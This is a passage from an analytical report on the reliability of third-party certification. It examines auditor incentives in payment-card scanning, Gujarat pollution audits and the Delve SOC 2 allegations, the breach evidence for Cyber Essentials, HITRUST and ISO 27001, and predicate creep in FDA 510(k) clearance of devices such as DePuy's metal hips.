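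The Council already has a way to do so. To be approved, scanning vendors must pass a supervised trial on a test site, and the Council told the researchers that it keeps changing these sites so that vendors cannot learn the answers. If it published how many planted faults each vendor found, merchants and banks could use the figures in the same way as the ones above. After approval, the Council warns or removes vendors based on customer feedback. This may catch a scanner that raises false alarms, but a merchant whose faults the scanner misses receives a certificate and has no reason to complain.

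## Asking who chose and paid the assessor

Every scanning service in the trial with planted faults was working for the shop it scanned. If one service refuses to pass a shop, the shop can buy a scan from another, and the bank will accept that pass just as readily. Several services reported faults in the shop and passed it anyway. One would expect this of firms that want repeat business, although the trial did not examine their motives.

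In early military computer security, the people who chose the tester shared the interests of those who would suffer if the product failed. The Ware Report of 1970 recommended that testers act for the head of the department or agency that ran the system. The National Security Agency later evaluated products itself under the Orange Book, a predecessor of Common Criteria. Vendors now pick the laboratory themselves, and Murdoch and colleagues expect them to prefer one that asks fewer questions or finishes sooner.

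One lenient laboratory can undermine a whole certification scheme. Suppose a strict laboratory passes 10% of inadequate products and a lenient one passes 80%. If vendors chose between them at random, 45% of inadequate products would pass. But if vendors that fail at the strict laboratory can try the lenient one without disclosing the failure, 82% will pass (10% at the first attempt, then 80% of the other 90%). A certificate would then raise a buyer's estimate that a product is adequate from 60% to about 65%, compared with 76% if vendors had only one attempt at a random laboratory.

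Murdoch and colleagues found no known case of a laboratory losing its license, so the threat of losing it is a weak incentive for laboratories to be strict.

Vaas (2007), in *Security Experts*, reported the same pressure on companies that scan merchants for the payment card standard. Jeremiah Grossman, founder of WhiteHat Security, an approved scanning vendor, said that some customers disputed the severity of faults because they needed to pass. "We sent them to another vendor we thought would pass them more easily," he said. Rich Mogull, a security consultant, said that merchants openly threatened to leave scanners that were too tough.

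Both men were describing their own experience, and neither gave figures. Russo, speaking for the card standard's Council, pointed to its "arduous" approval test for scanning tools. Such a test can show that a scanner can find faults, but not that its owner will stand by the findings when a paying customer objects. Russo also said the Council had no role in forensic investigations after a breach, so it would not check whether a breached merchant's assessor had been careless.

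### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that this arrangement corrupts audits comes from a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Highly polluting plants there had to hire an auditor to visit three times a year and measure their emissions.

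Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit a plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. Despite these rules, plants and auditors said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200). Plants that reported a payment had paid about 24,000 rupees on average, which was still less than an honest audit would usually cost. Some auditors were therefore probably skipping some of the measurements.

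All 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions took part. The researchers randomly chose half of them for a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- An independent technical agency repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
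- In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched those of the agency.

The agency also repeated some readings at plants under the old system, where 29% of audits falsely showed pollution below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under it. The new system reduced false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and the improvement held when the researchers compared each auditor's work across the two, so a different choice of auditors cannot explain it.

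The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at those with the highest readings. Those plants faced the greatest risk from honest reports, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for emissions far above the limit.

The 29% is a share of all audits, whereas the false-pass rate counts only plants that break the limit. If half of all readings were truly too high, for example, the false-pass rate would be 58% under the old system and 12% under the new one. If auditors also passed 95% of the plants that met the limit, a pass would raise the probability that a plant met the limit from 50% to 62% under the old system and from 50% to 89% under the new one.

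Because the experiment tested all four changes together, it cannot show which of them worked. Other data suggest that paying for accuracy helped separately in the second year. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the results may not apply to other sectors.

### What carries over to security

Security auditors have the same reason to please their clients, and the Gujarat results make it hard to argue that professional rules are enough to stop them. But a second visit can check a pollution reading, whereas if two security teams find different faults at the same company, one may have been lenient or they may have looked in different places. Planting faults solves this problem by giving the test a known right answer. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by Rahman (2012) that proposes a similar check, in which the person paying for an inspection secretly changes something and sees whether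 the inspector reports it.

Auditors in Gujarat also had instruments that worked, so their reports became useful once they had a reason to report honestly. But a security assessor with a weak test can be honest and still pass most inadequate firms. Changing who pays would therefore remove only part of the false assurance.

The regulator in Gujarat could close plants and cut off their water and electricity, powers that most security schemes lack. A software company that dislikes its assigned SOC 2 auditor can seek a different kind of certificate.

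### The allegations against Delve

Companies seeking a SOC 2 report often buy software to help them prepare for the audit, and the seller may also introduce them to an auditor. Delve, the compliance start-up mentioned earlier, is one such seller. In March 2026, DeepDelver (2026), an anonymous author who claims to work for a former Delve customer, alleged in *Delve* that the company wrote the auditors' conclusions and that the auditors merely signed them.

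The allegation rests mainly on files that had been accessible through a public spreadsheet. DeepDelver found one sentence about security software in 493 of the 494 files, and two other stock sentences in 493 and 492. This finding is narrower than the best-known claim, repeated by Chio in Corporate Compliance Insights, that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical. The repeated sentences came from the system description, which the audited company is responsible for, and by themselves they show only that the companies used the same template.

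According to DeepDelver, all 259 Type II reports stated that the auditor could not test the control on staff changes because no significant changes had occurred. If each company independently had a 99% chance of no such change, the chance that none of the 259 had one would be about 7%. At 95%, it would be about 2 in a million. All 259 reports were also missing the same word in a sentence about security incidents. Some files allegedly contained the auditor's verdict before the customer had filled in its system description.

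However, these files were drafts. An auditor could start with a standard text, do real tests and correct the draft before signing it. Checking this would require the final reports and the auditors' working papers, which should show who tested what and when.

Delve denies the allegations and says that independent auditors issued the reports. After customers received an anonymous email in December 2025, its chief executive told them that their reports were valid and that human error had exposed a document with links to draft reports. According to Hindustan Times' *Indian-origin founder breaks silence on allegations against startup Delve*, in April 2026 the company blamed a cyberattack by someone who had bought its service under false pretenses. It said the posts mixed fabricated claims with data taken out of context, and that every compliance platform uses policy templates. It also apologized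 for growing too fast and offered customers free new audits and penetration tests. Y Combinator, the start-up investor that had backed Delve, parted ways with it.

How the files got out doesn't affect whether they are genuine. The independent auditors' signatures on the reports aren't enough either, because the auditors allegedly signed without testing anything. No court or regulator appears to have published a finding on either side's account.

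### Fabrication and honest weakness

If an auditor writes the conclusions before gathering the evidence, adequate and inadequate firms get the same result. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the report should not change a buyer's belief about the firm. But an honest auditor who samples too few accounts, or relies too much on asking staff, will still catch some bad firms.

Better tests cannot fix fabrication, because nobody runs them, but buyers can check for it by asking for the evidence behind a claim. DeepDelver says they could not produce a penetration test that was listed as done on the company's published security page, and that they lost several deals during such reviews. By the same account, many other buyers did not look at the report at all.

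### The accountants' response

In February 2026, before DeepDelver's post, the AICPA's Journal of Accountancy warned about promises of "fast and easy" reports and quoted a specialist who wanted substandard firms reported to their state boards. It added that accountants can be liable if they endorse false claims a third party makes on their behalf.

*SOC engagements* (Journal of Accountancy, April 2026) describes how a software seller can compromise an auditor. The seller may provide most of the auditor's clients, set the deadline, or sell the software and audit as one package at a price it controls. Some contracts forbid the seller and auditor to criticize each other. An auditor who annoys such a seller may lose hundreds of clients, not just the one fee it would risk by failing an ordinary client. DeepDelver claims that two audit firms handled more than 99% of Delve's clients over six months.

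The AICPA says in a notice on its *System and Organization Controls* page that it is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor, which it does not name. It says it will act against members who broke professional standards and refer unlicensed firms to state boards where appropriate.

According to the Journal of Accountancy, the institute has also told peer reviewers, the accountants who inspect other firms' work, to treat copied audits as failing professional standards. The inspected firm may then have to change its quality controls or let an outsider review its completed work. Experts recheck some of the peer reviewers' conclusions.

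This should make copied reports riskier. But enrolled firms need a review only once every three years, according to the AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025), and they normally choose and pay their own reviewer.

The AICPA proposed an update to the SOC 2 criteria on October 28, 2026, according to its *Audit & Assurance* page. The *Journal of Accountancy* gives mid-January as the comment deadline. New criteria can improve what auditors look for, but the audited company will still hire the auditor.

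### Suing the assessor

Banks and insurers have tried to make assessors pay for breaches. In March 2014, Trustmark National Bank and Green Bank sued Target and Trustwave, alleging that Trustwave had assessed Target's compliance with the card standard. They soon withdrew the suit, so no court decided whether the assessment had been careless. In 2018, Lexington and Beazley, two of Heartland's insurers, sued Trustwave to recover about $30 million they had paid out over its breach. Trustwave disputed the claims, and it is unclear how the case ended.

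An assessor's contract often caps the damages a client can claim by suing, sometimes at the amount of the fee. The same cap normally applies to an insurer that sues in the client's place, even if the insurer's loss is thousands of times larger.

Outsiders such as banks have no contract with the assessor, so they usually have to show that it owed them a duty of care. American courts have long been reluctant to find such a duty. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants certified the balance sheet of a rubber dealer that was in fact insolvent, and a lender relied on it. New York's highest court held that the accountants were not liable to the lender for mere negligence, because one slip could expose them to claims of any size from any number of people. Many states now let outsiders sue if the accountant knew that they, or a limited group they belong to, would receive the information.

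The same court allowed the lender to pursue a claim of fraud, so outsiders can more easily sue an auditor who invents results than one who is careless. An auditor who competently follows a weak standard is the hardest to sue, because they may not have been negligent at all. Lawsuits therefore put little pressure on anyone to replace an immature test.

### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it changes | Main weakness |
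|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Firms cannot shop for an easy assessor | The assessor may lack the right expertise |
| Fixed fees from a central pool | Assessors lose no income by failing a firm | They may do as little work as possible for the fee |
| Repeat testing | Invented or careless results may come to light | Both assessors can miss the same faults |
| Published reports | Buyers can compare assessors' work | Technical details may help attackers |
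| License withdrawal | A lenient assessor can lose all its clients | Somebody must first detect the leniency and be willing to act |

License withdrawal does little on its own. Under its old system, Gujarat already had that penalty and limited how long an auditor could stay with one plant, but 29% of audits were still false passes. The penalty also needs regular checks. If an inspector repeats a random 20% of audits, an assessor who invents results for one client has an 80% chance of escaping detection. The chance falls to 33% for five clients and to less than 4% for 15, the most that one audit team in Gujarat could take on in a year.

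The card brands are well placed to try all these measures together, since merchants who want to accept cards cannot easily leave. They could assign scanning vendors at random, pay them from a common fund and send them to test shops with planted faults. In Common Criteria, assignment would have to take account of skills, because a laboratory that is good at smart cards may know little about firewalls. Publishing the assessor's name, the time it spent and how many planted faults it usually finds would help buyers, even without every technical detail.

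SOC 2 has no authority that can assign auditors to companies. A large customer can still require in the contract that the vendor use an auditor the customer approves, or it can pay for a second test of the controls it cares about most.

Buyers without that power should at least ask who introduced the auditor, who set the fee, and how often the auditor's clients fail. DeepDelver says Delve's staff boasted that it had never failed an audit. Even the lenient test in the earlier vendor example, which fails 11% of vendors, would pass 100 vendors in a row only about once in 115,000 tries. A perfect record can be legitimate if clients fix their faults before the auditor finishes, but then the auditor should be able to show what the clients fixed.

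## Whether certified organizations suffer fewer breaches

A certificate from a lenient assessor can still do some good if a firm must install basic protections to get it. This is the best argument for certifying with imperfect tests, and it is strongest for firms that had almost no protection before.

A forerunner of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) investigated attacks on several large organizations. The attackers were capable but used ordinary techniques. According to the NCSC, one or more of five basic controls would have stopped them from getting further. The controls are firewalls, secure settings, limits on user accounts, protection against malware, and prompt security updates. In 2014 the government launched a certificate, Cyber Essentials, based on these controls. The basic version is a self-assessment that a certifier reviews, while Cyber Essentials Plus adds independent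 testing.

In a survey for the *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), which Britain's science and technology department commissioned from a research firm, 35% of users said they first got certified mainly because a contract required it. Only 16% mainly wanted to improve their own security, and 53% used no other security scheme. Even a weak test is useful if it makes a company replace old machines. One large company discovered through the certification process that it had 500 to 600 machines at the end of their working life.

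### Lancaster's test of the five controls

*Basic Cyber Hygiene*, by Such, Ciholas and colleagues, reports a government-sponsored study, begun at Lancaster University, of whether the controls would stop common attacks over the internet. The team drew 200 flaws at random from the 10,488 in a public database for the two years before 2015, then examined the networks of four small and medium-sized firms: a finance company, a scientific services group, a web developer and a hotel business. Two researchers independently judged whether the controls would protect each firm from each flaw that applied to it.

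Of the 200 flaws, 137 applied to at least one firm. The controls fully dealt with 95 of these (69%), partly dealt with 40 (29%) and did not deal with the other 2. In 38 of the 40 partial cases, the firm would have to wait for a vendor to release a fix.

The researchers did not attack the networks, and they assumed that each firm applied the controls almost perfectly. They also left out phishing, dishonest staff and targeted attacks. They note that how closely certified firms follow the rules is a separate question.

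DSIT cites an earlier report on the same research as showing that the five controls mitigated 99% of vulnerabilities, and that none were mitigated without them. The 99% appears to include partial protection, since 135 of 137 is 98.5%. The "none" applies to networks with none of the five controls, but many uncertified firms have some of them.

### The insurance figures

The UK government most often cites evidence from insurance claims. DSIT reports an NCSC figure, based on claims in 2022, that certified organizations made 80% fewer claims than uncertified ones with the same policy. In the speech *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a minister later put the difference at 92% and presented it as proof. A government press release repeated the 92% and added "proving it works".

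These percentages don't show how many policies or claims they are based on. If both are right, certified firms went from making a fifth as many claims as other firms to about a twelfth as many, although the basic controls stayed the same. Such a jump could easily happen if there were few claims.

How firms get their insurance may also affect the comparison. Cyber Essentials comes with insurance at no extra cost. If the comparison includes those policies, many certified firms got cover without seeking it, while the uncertified firms chose to buy it, perhaps because they expected to need it.

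### How selection can create the whole effect

Suppose certification has no effect on breaches. Of 10,000 firms, 2,000 are careful and have a 1% chance of a breach each year. The other 8,000 are careless and have a 10% chance. A quarter of the careful firms get certified, but only 1 in 200 of the careless ones do.

| Group | Firms | Expected breaches | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified, careful | 500 | 5 | 1% |
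| Certified, careless | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| All certified | 540 | 9 | 1.7% |
| Uncertified, careful | 1,500 | 15 | 1% |
| Uncertified, careless | 7,960 | 796 | 10% |
| All uncertified | 9,460 | 811 | 8.6% |

Certified firms have 81% fewer breaches, about the same as the first insurance figure, even though the certificate did nothing.

If certification only selects for careful firms, the gap between certified and uncertified firms cannot be larger than the gap between careful and careless ones. For selection alone to produce an 80% difference, careful firms must be at least 5 times safer than careless ones, and for a 92% difference, at least 12.5 times safer.

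Certified firms seem to be unusually careful. In a 2023 government survey that DSIT cites, 66% of businesses with Cyber Essentials had a formal plan for responding to incidents, compared with 18% of others. DSIT's own respondents rated how fully they would have put the controls in place without the certificate at between 8.4 and 9.2 out of 10, depending on the control, though DSIT suspects they overrated themselves. Certified firms could also be very different from the rest, because fewer than 1% of the more than 5 million eligible organizations held a certificate in early 2024, according to The Record. But carefulness alone would have to make a very large difference to explain the 92%, so the controls may well account for part of it.

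### Size, detection and reporting

Differences in size between certified and uncertified firms can hide a real benefit of certification. About 31% of Britain's large private businesses hold Cyber Essentials certificates, compared with 0.2% of those with fewer than 10 staff. Firms with 50 or more staff make up 31% of certificate holders but about 1% of all firms.

Suppose that larger firms have a 30% chance of a breach each year and smaller ones a 4% chance, and that certification halves both. Certified firms would still have a higher breach rate, 6.0% against 4.3%, because a much greater share of them are large. A fair comparison therefore has to match firms by size.

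Certified firms may also be better at noticing attacks. This could explain why, in an earlier survey that DSIT cites, 50% of Cyber Essentials users reported being targeted in the past year, compared with 24% of organizations that had never certified. Better detection can hide a lower breach rate. If certified firms have a true breach rate of 5% and detect 80% of breaches, and other firms have a rate of 10% and detect 40%, both groups will report 4%.

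Public records don't settle whether certified organizations suffer fewer breaches. The Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *2026 Midyear Data Breach Report* (2026) found that 5,429 official filings in the United States in the first half of 2026 described only 1,969 separate breaches. According to the ITRC's *Malicious Insiders Surge as H1 2026 Data Compromises Set Pace* (2026), only 24% of breach notices in the same period explained how the attack happened. Without that information, researchers can't tell whether the certified controls should have stopped the attack.

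### HITRUST's breach rates

HITRUST is an American company that issues certificates against its own security framework, about a quarter of them in healthcare. HITRUST's *2026 Trust Report* (2026) gives the share of certified environments that reported no breach each year:

| Year | Reported no breach |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 99.36% |
| 2023 | 99.36% |
| 2024 | 99.41% |
| 2025 | 99.62% |

HITRUST compares these rates with surveys in which at least 40% of companies had been breached, but the rates and the surveys measure different things. One survey counts attacks as well as breaches, and another covers only companies with revenue above $1 billion. HITRUST counts only breaches inside the certified environment, which may be one system in a large company. A company with ten independent systems, each with a 5% chance of a breach, has a 40% chance of at least one.

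HITRUST also relies partly on certified organizations to report their own breaches, as their contracts require. It monitors public sources, and for its most extensive certificate, an assessor checks for breaches after one year. All three methods could miss an unnoticed breach. HITRUST says that only 0.56% of certified environments reported a breach "over the prior four years", but that figure is the yearly average. An environment certified for all four years would have had about a 2.2% chance of reporting at least one breach.

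HITRUST adds that none of the 50 largest healthcare breaches of 2025 in a federal database occurred in a certified environment. The strength of this evidence depends on how many of the organizations at risk were certified. If 2% were, and they were no safer than the rest, there would be a 36% chance of finding none among the 50. If 10% were, the chance would be 0.5%.

### ISO 27001 and hospitals

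ISO 27001 is an international standard for how an organization manages information security. Much of the research on its effects measures share prices instead of breaches. One reason, according to *The stock market impact of information security* (2019), is that the return on security spending is hard to measure and few firms try. One such study, *The effect of information security certification announcements on the market value*, found that share prices rose unusually after 111 announcements of certification. Investors welcomed the news, but they may have been expecting new contracts rather than better security.

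PECB, a certification company, claimed in *No ISO 27001 certified companies among largest data breaches 2014 2015* that certified firms had escaped the worst attacks. This is weak evidence for the same reason HITRUST's list of 50 is. By PECB's own figures, only about 24,000 companies worldwide were certified in 2014.

An ISO 27001 certificate doesn't guarantee that an organization meets the five basic controls in Cyber Essentials. DSIT surveyed 53 organizations that used ISO 27001 but had never held Cyber Essentials, and 42% said they met only some of the controls.

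The breach record of South Korea's ISMS-P certificate, which is modeled on ISO 27001, looks worse than HITRUST's. Asia Business Daily's *Get-Out-of-Fines* reports that 27 of 263 certified companies, about 10%, had suffered data breaches of varying size, and that the authorities had revoked no certificates by December 2025. But this total isn't a yearly rate, and the article gives no figure for similar uncertified companies.

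Peer-reviewed studies of American hospitals treat cause and effect more carefully, with mixed results. *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (Kwon and Johnson, 2013), a study of 243 hospitals, found that compliance did not affect actual security in hospitals with mature security operations. This fits the idea that certification adds little for organizations that already do the basics.

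*Meaningful Healthcare Security* (Kwon and Johnson, 2018) studied hospitals that attested to meeting federal rules on electronic health records, including rules on protecting patients' data. It matched these hospitals with similar ones and compared how breaches changed in each group. The effect of attestation depended on the kind of breach, and the study found no link between attestation and malicious breaches by insiders.

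Buying more security technology doesn't reliably reduce breaches either. Security Magazine's *Greater Hospital IT Security Doesn't Mean Fewer Cyberattacks* (2018) describes a study in which hospitals that used more of it did not have fewer breaches.

### Whether certificates displace other security work

The available evidence is indirect, but most of it suggests that working to pass doesn't make firms neglect threats the certificate doesn't cover. In DSIT's survey, 76% of users had taken security measures beyond the five controls. However, these firms may have been more careful to begin with, and two of those interviewed called the self-assessment a "tick-box" exercise for winning contracts.

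According to a stronger study (Temple University, 2025), joining a network for sharing patient records reduced hospitals' risk of a breach by 35%, because the hospitals invested more in security. The result shows that an outside commitment can increase security work instead of replacing it, although membership of such a network is not a certificate.

The evidence is clearer that buyers check suppliers less when they have certificates. DSIT found that 48% of users saved time checking a supplier's security when it had Cyber Essentials, and 59% did when it had the Plus version. DSIT counts this as a benefit, and it is one if buyers skip only the questions that the certificate covers. If they also skip questions about phishing or dishonest staff, they bear the kind of loss calculated in the earlier vendor example for a buyer who dropped an inspection.

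### A study that could answer the question

DSIT's evaluation surveyed 606 current or former users and 516 organizations that had never certified. DSIT did not try to measure certification's effect on breaches, because successful attacks may be rare and victims may not disclose them. It considered tracking firms before and after certification, but chose the comparison survey partly because it was quicker.

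A randomized trial would be the most convincing design. The government could recruit uncertified firms, choose half at random, and offer them free help with certification. Researchers would then compare breaches among all the firms that received the offer with breaches among all those that didn't, whether or not they certified, because comparing only the firms that accepted would reintroduce selection bias.

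Suppose 5% of firms normally suffer a breach each year, certification halves the risk, and half of the firms offered help with certification obtain it. The breach rate in the offered group would fall to 3.75%. A one-year trial would need about 4,200 firms in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. A trial of that size would be large but feasible, since more than 31,000 British organizations certify each year.

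A third group could receive help with the controls but no certificate, which would separate the effect of the controls from that of the assessment. Researchers should install the same monitoring in every group, so that better detection in one group isn't mistaken for more breaches.

If a trial is impossible, governments can phase in a certification requirement, one group of firms at a time. Researchers can then compare changes in breaches at firms that already have to certify with changes at similar firms that don't yet. South Korea may offer a chance to do this. MLex's *South Korea to tighten data-security certification standards, add post-breach audits* (2025) describes plans that would in effect make ISMS-P mandatory for important systems at public bodies and telecom operators. According to the law firm Shin & Kim, the government announced its reforms in April 2026, after breaches at certified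 companies had exposed a gap between compliance on paper and actual security.

A single customer's requirement to certify is weaker evidence, although it also reduces selection bias. The NCSC's *Cyber Essentials FAQs* describe a wealth manager that asked more than 2,800 partner firms to get Cyber Essentials Plus and had around 80% fewer incidents. Without a similar group of firms that did not have to certify, nobody can tell how much of the drop the certificate caused.

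### Controls, certificates and readers

The five controls probably work against common internet attacks if firms maintain them. The Lancaster study directly supports this, though only in theory, and prompt updates and fewer open connections very likely help. How much the controls help in practice is unknown.

A Cyber Essentials certificate also probably identifies safer firms of a given size. As with the privacy seals, a buyer choosing between existing suppliers doesn't need to know whether certification made them safer, but a buyer who makes certification compulsory does. In the selection example, certified firms had a breach rate of 1.7%. If every firm had to certify, that rate would rise to 8.2%, the same as the rate for all firms before the requirement. A third of the users in DSIT's survey were considering requiring certification from their suppliers. For HITRUST and ISO 27001, the published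 figures don't establish whether certified organizations are safer than similar uncertified ones.

Readers have good reason to overestimate these certificates. The UK government's *Cyber Essentials scheme* page claims the scheme helps protect against "almost all cyber threats", but DSIT's evaluation notes that it does not address more advanced, targeted attacks. In an online experiment with 202 participants, *The Effects of ISO 27001 Certificate and CSR Performance on Investors' Responses* found that an independent certificate softened investors' negative reactions to a breach. Neither the experiment nor DSIT's survey compared the breach rate readers expect from certified firms with the actual rate, so the size of the overestimate remains unmeasured.

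## What FDA 510(k) clearance shows about a medical device

Medical device failures are easier to count than security breaches, because the FDA publishes recalls and several countries keep registers of implants that surgeons have had to replace. Researchers can use these records to compare what 510(k) clearance is supposed to show about a device with what happened afterwards.

US law sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Toothbrushes are in class I, infusion pumps in class II and implantable pacemakers in class III. Class II devices usually need clearance. Class III devices are supposed to need premarket approval, which depends on evidence that the device itself is safe and effective, not on its resemblance to an older one. About 98% of devices that need a review before sale go through clearance, according to the lawyer Jeffrey Shapiro in *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review*.

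### How the FDA decides that two devices are equivalent

1. The manufacturer names a predicate, the older device with which it wants the FDA to compare the new one. According to FDA's *Find a Predicate Device*, this can be a device sold before May 28, 1976, when the current law took effect, or one the agency has since moved out of class III. It can also be a device that itself got clearance, which is how chains of predicates form.
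2. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate.
3. Reviewers compare the technology, such as the materials, the design and the source of energy. If it is the same, the devices are equivalent.
4. If the technology differs, reviewers ask whether the difference raises new questions of safety or effectiveness. A new battery in an infusion pump raises a familiar question, whether the pump will keep running. Software that chooses the dose raises a new one, and the device would then fail the comparison.
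5. If the questions are familiar, the manufacturer must supply data showing that the new device is at least as safe and effective as the old one. Laboratory tests are often enough.
6. The FDA clears the device, usually within 90 days. FDA guidance notes that the agency does not inspect the factory first.

For premarket approval, the manufacturer must provide reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, which generally requires a clinical trial. In *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021) counted an average of 31 approvals and 2,825 clearances a year between 2008 and 2017. Approval has weaknesses too. In earlier research they cite, only 27% of the studies behind approved heart devices were randomized.

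The FDA rarely refuses clearance. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States* cites government figures showing that the agency cleared 90% of 13,199 submissions for class I and II devices from 2003 to 2007. Suppose that 60 of every 100 submitted devices were adequate, as in the earlier vendor example, and that the 10 not cleared were all inadequate. Then 60 of the 90 cleared devices would be adequate, so clearance could raise a buyer's confidence in a device by at most seven percentage points, from 60% to 67%.

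This calculation leaves out the rules' effect before anyone applies. Manufacturers run laboratory tests because the FDA will ask for them, and they presumably don't submit devices that have no chance of clearance. A high clearance rate therefore doesn't mean the whole system is useless.

### From a 28 mm hip to a 63 mm hip

An artificial hip has a ball, attached to the thighbone, that turns in a cup in the pelvis. In a metal-on-metal hip, both surfaces are metal. These hips were in class III, but a temporary exception let the FDA clear them. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg's *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013) explains that the exception covered class III devices until the FDA either moved them to a lower class or required premarket approval. In 1990 Congress told the agency to schedule the end of the exception, but in December 2012, 19 types of class III device could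 still get clearance.

The manufacturer DePuy used the exception for a series of hip implants. The table draws on filings for the DePuy Pinnacle Metal-On-Metal Acetabular Cup Liners, the DePuy ASR Modular Acetabular Cup System and the DePuy ASR XL Modular Acetabular Cup System, which the consultancy Innolitics has republished.

| Cleared | Device | Diameter of ball | Predicates |
|---|---|---|---|
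| October 2000 | Pinnacle metal liner | 28 mm | DePuy's Ultima metal hip |
| August 2005 | ASR | 39–55 mm | Pinnacle metal liners, Wright Medical's Transcend hip and Ultima parts |
| July 2008 | ASR XL | 57–63 mm | ASR, ASR 300, larger sizes of Transcend and four other components |

Each filing looks reasonable compared with the one before it. In 2000 DePuy described the Pinnacle liner as "nearly identical" to the Ultima one, as Innolitics quotes it. In 2008 it wrote of the ASR XL that "a modification is simply being made to add additional cup sizes". But over those eight years the ball more than doubled in diameter, and the cup changed from a liner locked inside a shell to a single piece of metal. DePuy provided no clinical data in either ASR filing. In the last filing it also cited larger versions of a competitor's hip, so the increase in size did not come only through its own products.

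Ardaugh and colleagues traced the ASR XL hip implant back through 95 devices and more than five decades. In September 2008, two months after the FDA cleared the XL, Australia's joint registry reported that surgeons were replacing the implant at a high rate. In 2010 the registry for England and Wales found that about 13% of patients had needed another operation within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. Surgeons there must have been using the implant by about 2005 for the registry to have five-year results in 2010. Some patients' results therefore existed before the FDA cleared the XL, but DePuy's published summary contains none.

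DePuy recalled the hip worldwide in August 2010. In UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013), Rita Redberg, a co-author of the hip article, says that the implants could be very painful and could release chromium into the blood, and that some people would need walkers or wheelchairs after repeated surgery. In May 2011 the FDA ordered manufacturers of metal-on-metal hips to study their products in use, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (2012).

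"Predicate creep" is the gradual change in devices from one clearance to the next. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* applies the term to metal hips and surgical meshes. If each comparison can miss a 5% increase in a device's failure rate, the rate could be 63% higher after ten generations (1.05^10), even though every device passed as equivalent to its predecessor. Also comparing each new device with a fixed reference device would stop such increases from accumulating unnoticed.

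Chains like this are common. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* started from 77 meshes cleared between 2013 and 2015 and found 771 links among 477 meshes. Some filings did not identify their predicates, so the researchers could not trace those chains further.

### The Institute of Medicine's 2011 report

The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent advisory body, whether the 510(k) process protected patients and promoted innovation. The institute's committee concluded in *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011) that clearance was generally not intended to evaluate safety and effectiveness, and that the process could not be made to do so as long as the standard was equivalence to any previously cleared device.

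Nobody had systematically assessed the individual devices sold before 1976 that began the chain of comparisons, so finding a later device as safe as one of them doesn't establish how safe either is. Since 1990, the law has allowed the FDA to demand clinical evidence when new technology makes it necessary, but only to decide whether the device is equivalent to its predicate. From 2005 to 2007, about 15% of the class II and III submissions that reached a decision involved new technology, and the FDA found 99.5% of those equivalent.

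The committee found that the available information could not support firm conclusions either way about whether cleared devices were safe. It saw no public-health crisis and thought that long use of the older devices gave some confidence in them. It recommended that the FDA gather the information it needed to design a replacement for the 510(k) process, and that Congress then enact it.

Pharmaceutical Processing World reported that Stephen Ubl, president of the device makers' association, said the committee's conclusions did not deserve "serious consideration" and that it wanted to replace the program with an "untried, unproven and unspecified" structure. "Unspecified" is fair, since the committee admitted that it lacked the information to design a replacement. But objecting to the replacement does not rebut the committee's criticism of the existing program. Jeffrey Shuren, then head of the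 FDA's device center, said the agency did not think the process should be eliminated but was open to improving it.

Defenders also argue that clearance helps new products reach patients. Pinar Karaca-Mandic, who has studied recalls of cleared devices, said in Medical Xpress' *Certain 510(k) medical device characteristics are associated with recalls* (2023) that it "energizes innovation and competition", though she wanted more guidance from regulators. The committee found too little evidence to tell whether the process helps or hinders innovation. Still, requiring a new clinical trial every time a manufacturer changes the handle on a well-understood instrument would be wasteful.

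The FDA has since made several changes:

- In 2014 the FDA (2014) published guidance that explains each decision in the comparison. It also rejected "split predicates", where a manufacturer takes the intended use from one older device and the technology from another.
- In 2016 the agency required premarket approval for metal-on-metal total hip replacements. In the same year it moved mesh for repairing pelvic organ prolapse through the vagina into class III.
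- The Johner Institute, a consultancy, lists guidance from 2018 on weighing benefits and risks when the technology differs, and a draft from September 2023 on choosing predicates. The draft advises manufacturers to avoid predicates with unresolved safety problems or recalls caused by their design.

These changes closed the route that the ASR XL had used and should make some chains safer. But the standard is still equivalence, so the committee's main conclusion still applies.

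### Recalls by pathway

Nearly all devices on the market are cleared devices, so they would account for most recalls even if they were safer than the rest. Critics have often pointed out that most serious recalls involve cleared devices. In one count for 2005 to 2009, 80 of the 113 highest-risk recalls (71%) did. To account for how many cleared devices there are, Dubin and colleagues counted every device that entered the market from 2008 to 2017, recalled or not, and followed them all to the end of 2019.

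| | 510(k) clearance | Premarket approval |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 28,246 | 310 |
| Recalled at least once | 3,012 (10.7%) | 84 (27.1%) |
| Recalled in the most serious category | 216 (0.8%) | 16 (5.2%) |
| Estimated chance of a recall within nine years | 12.6% | 32.0% |

Approved devices had 2.7 times the recall rate of cleared ones, and 7.3 times the rate of the most serious recalls, after allowing for time on the market. Approved devices are riskier to begin with, and manufacturers more often have to keep studying them after approval, which helps find faults, so the higher rates don't mean that clearance is the better test. The pattern may differ between specialties. In orthopedics, manufacturers recalled 578 of 5,375 cleared devices (10.8%) but only 1 of 24 approved ones, although one recall is too few to draw conclusions from.

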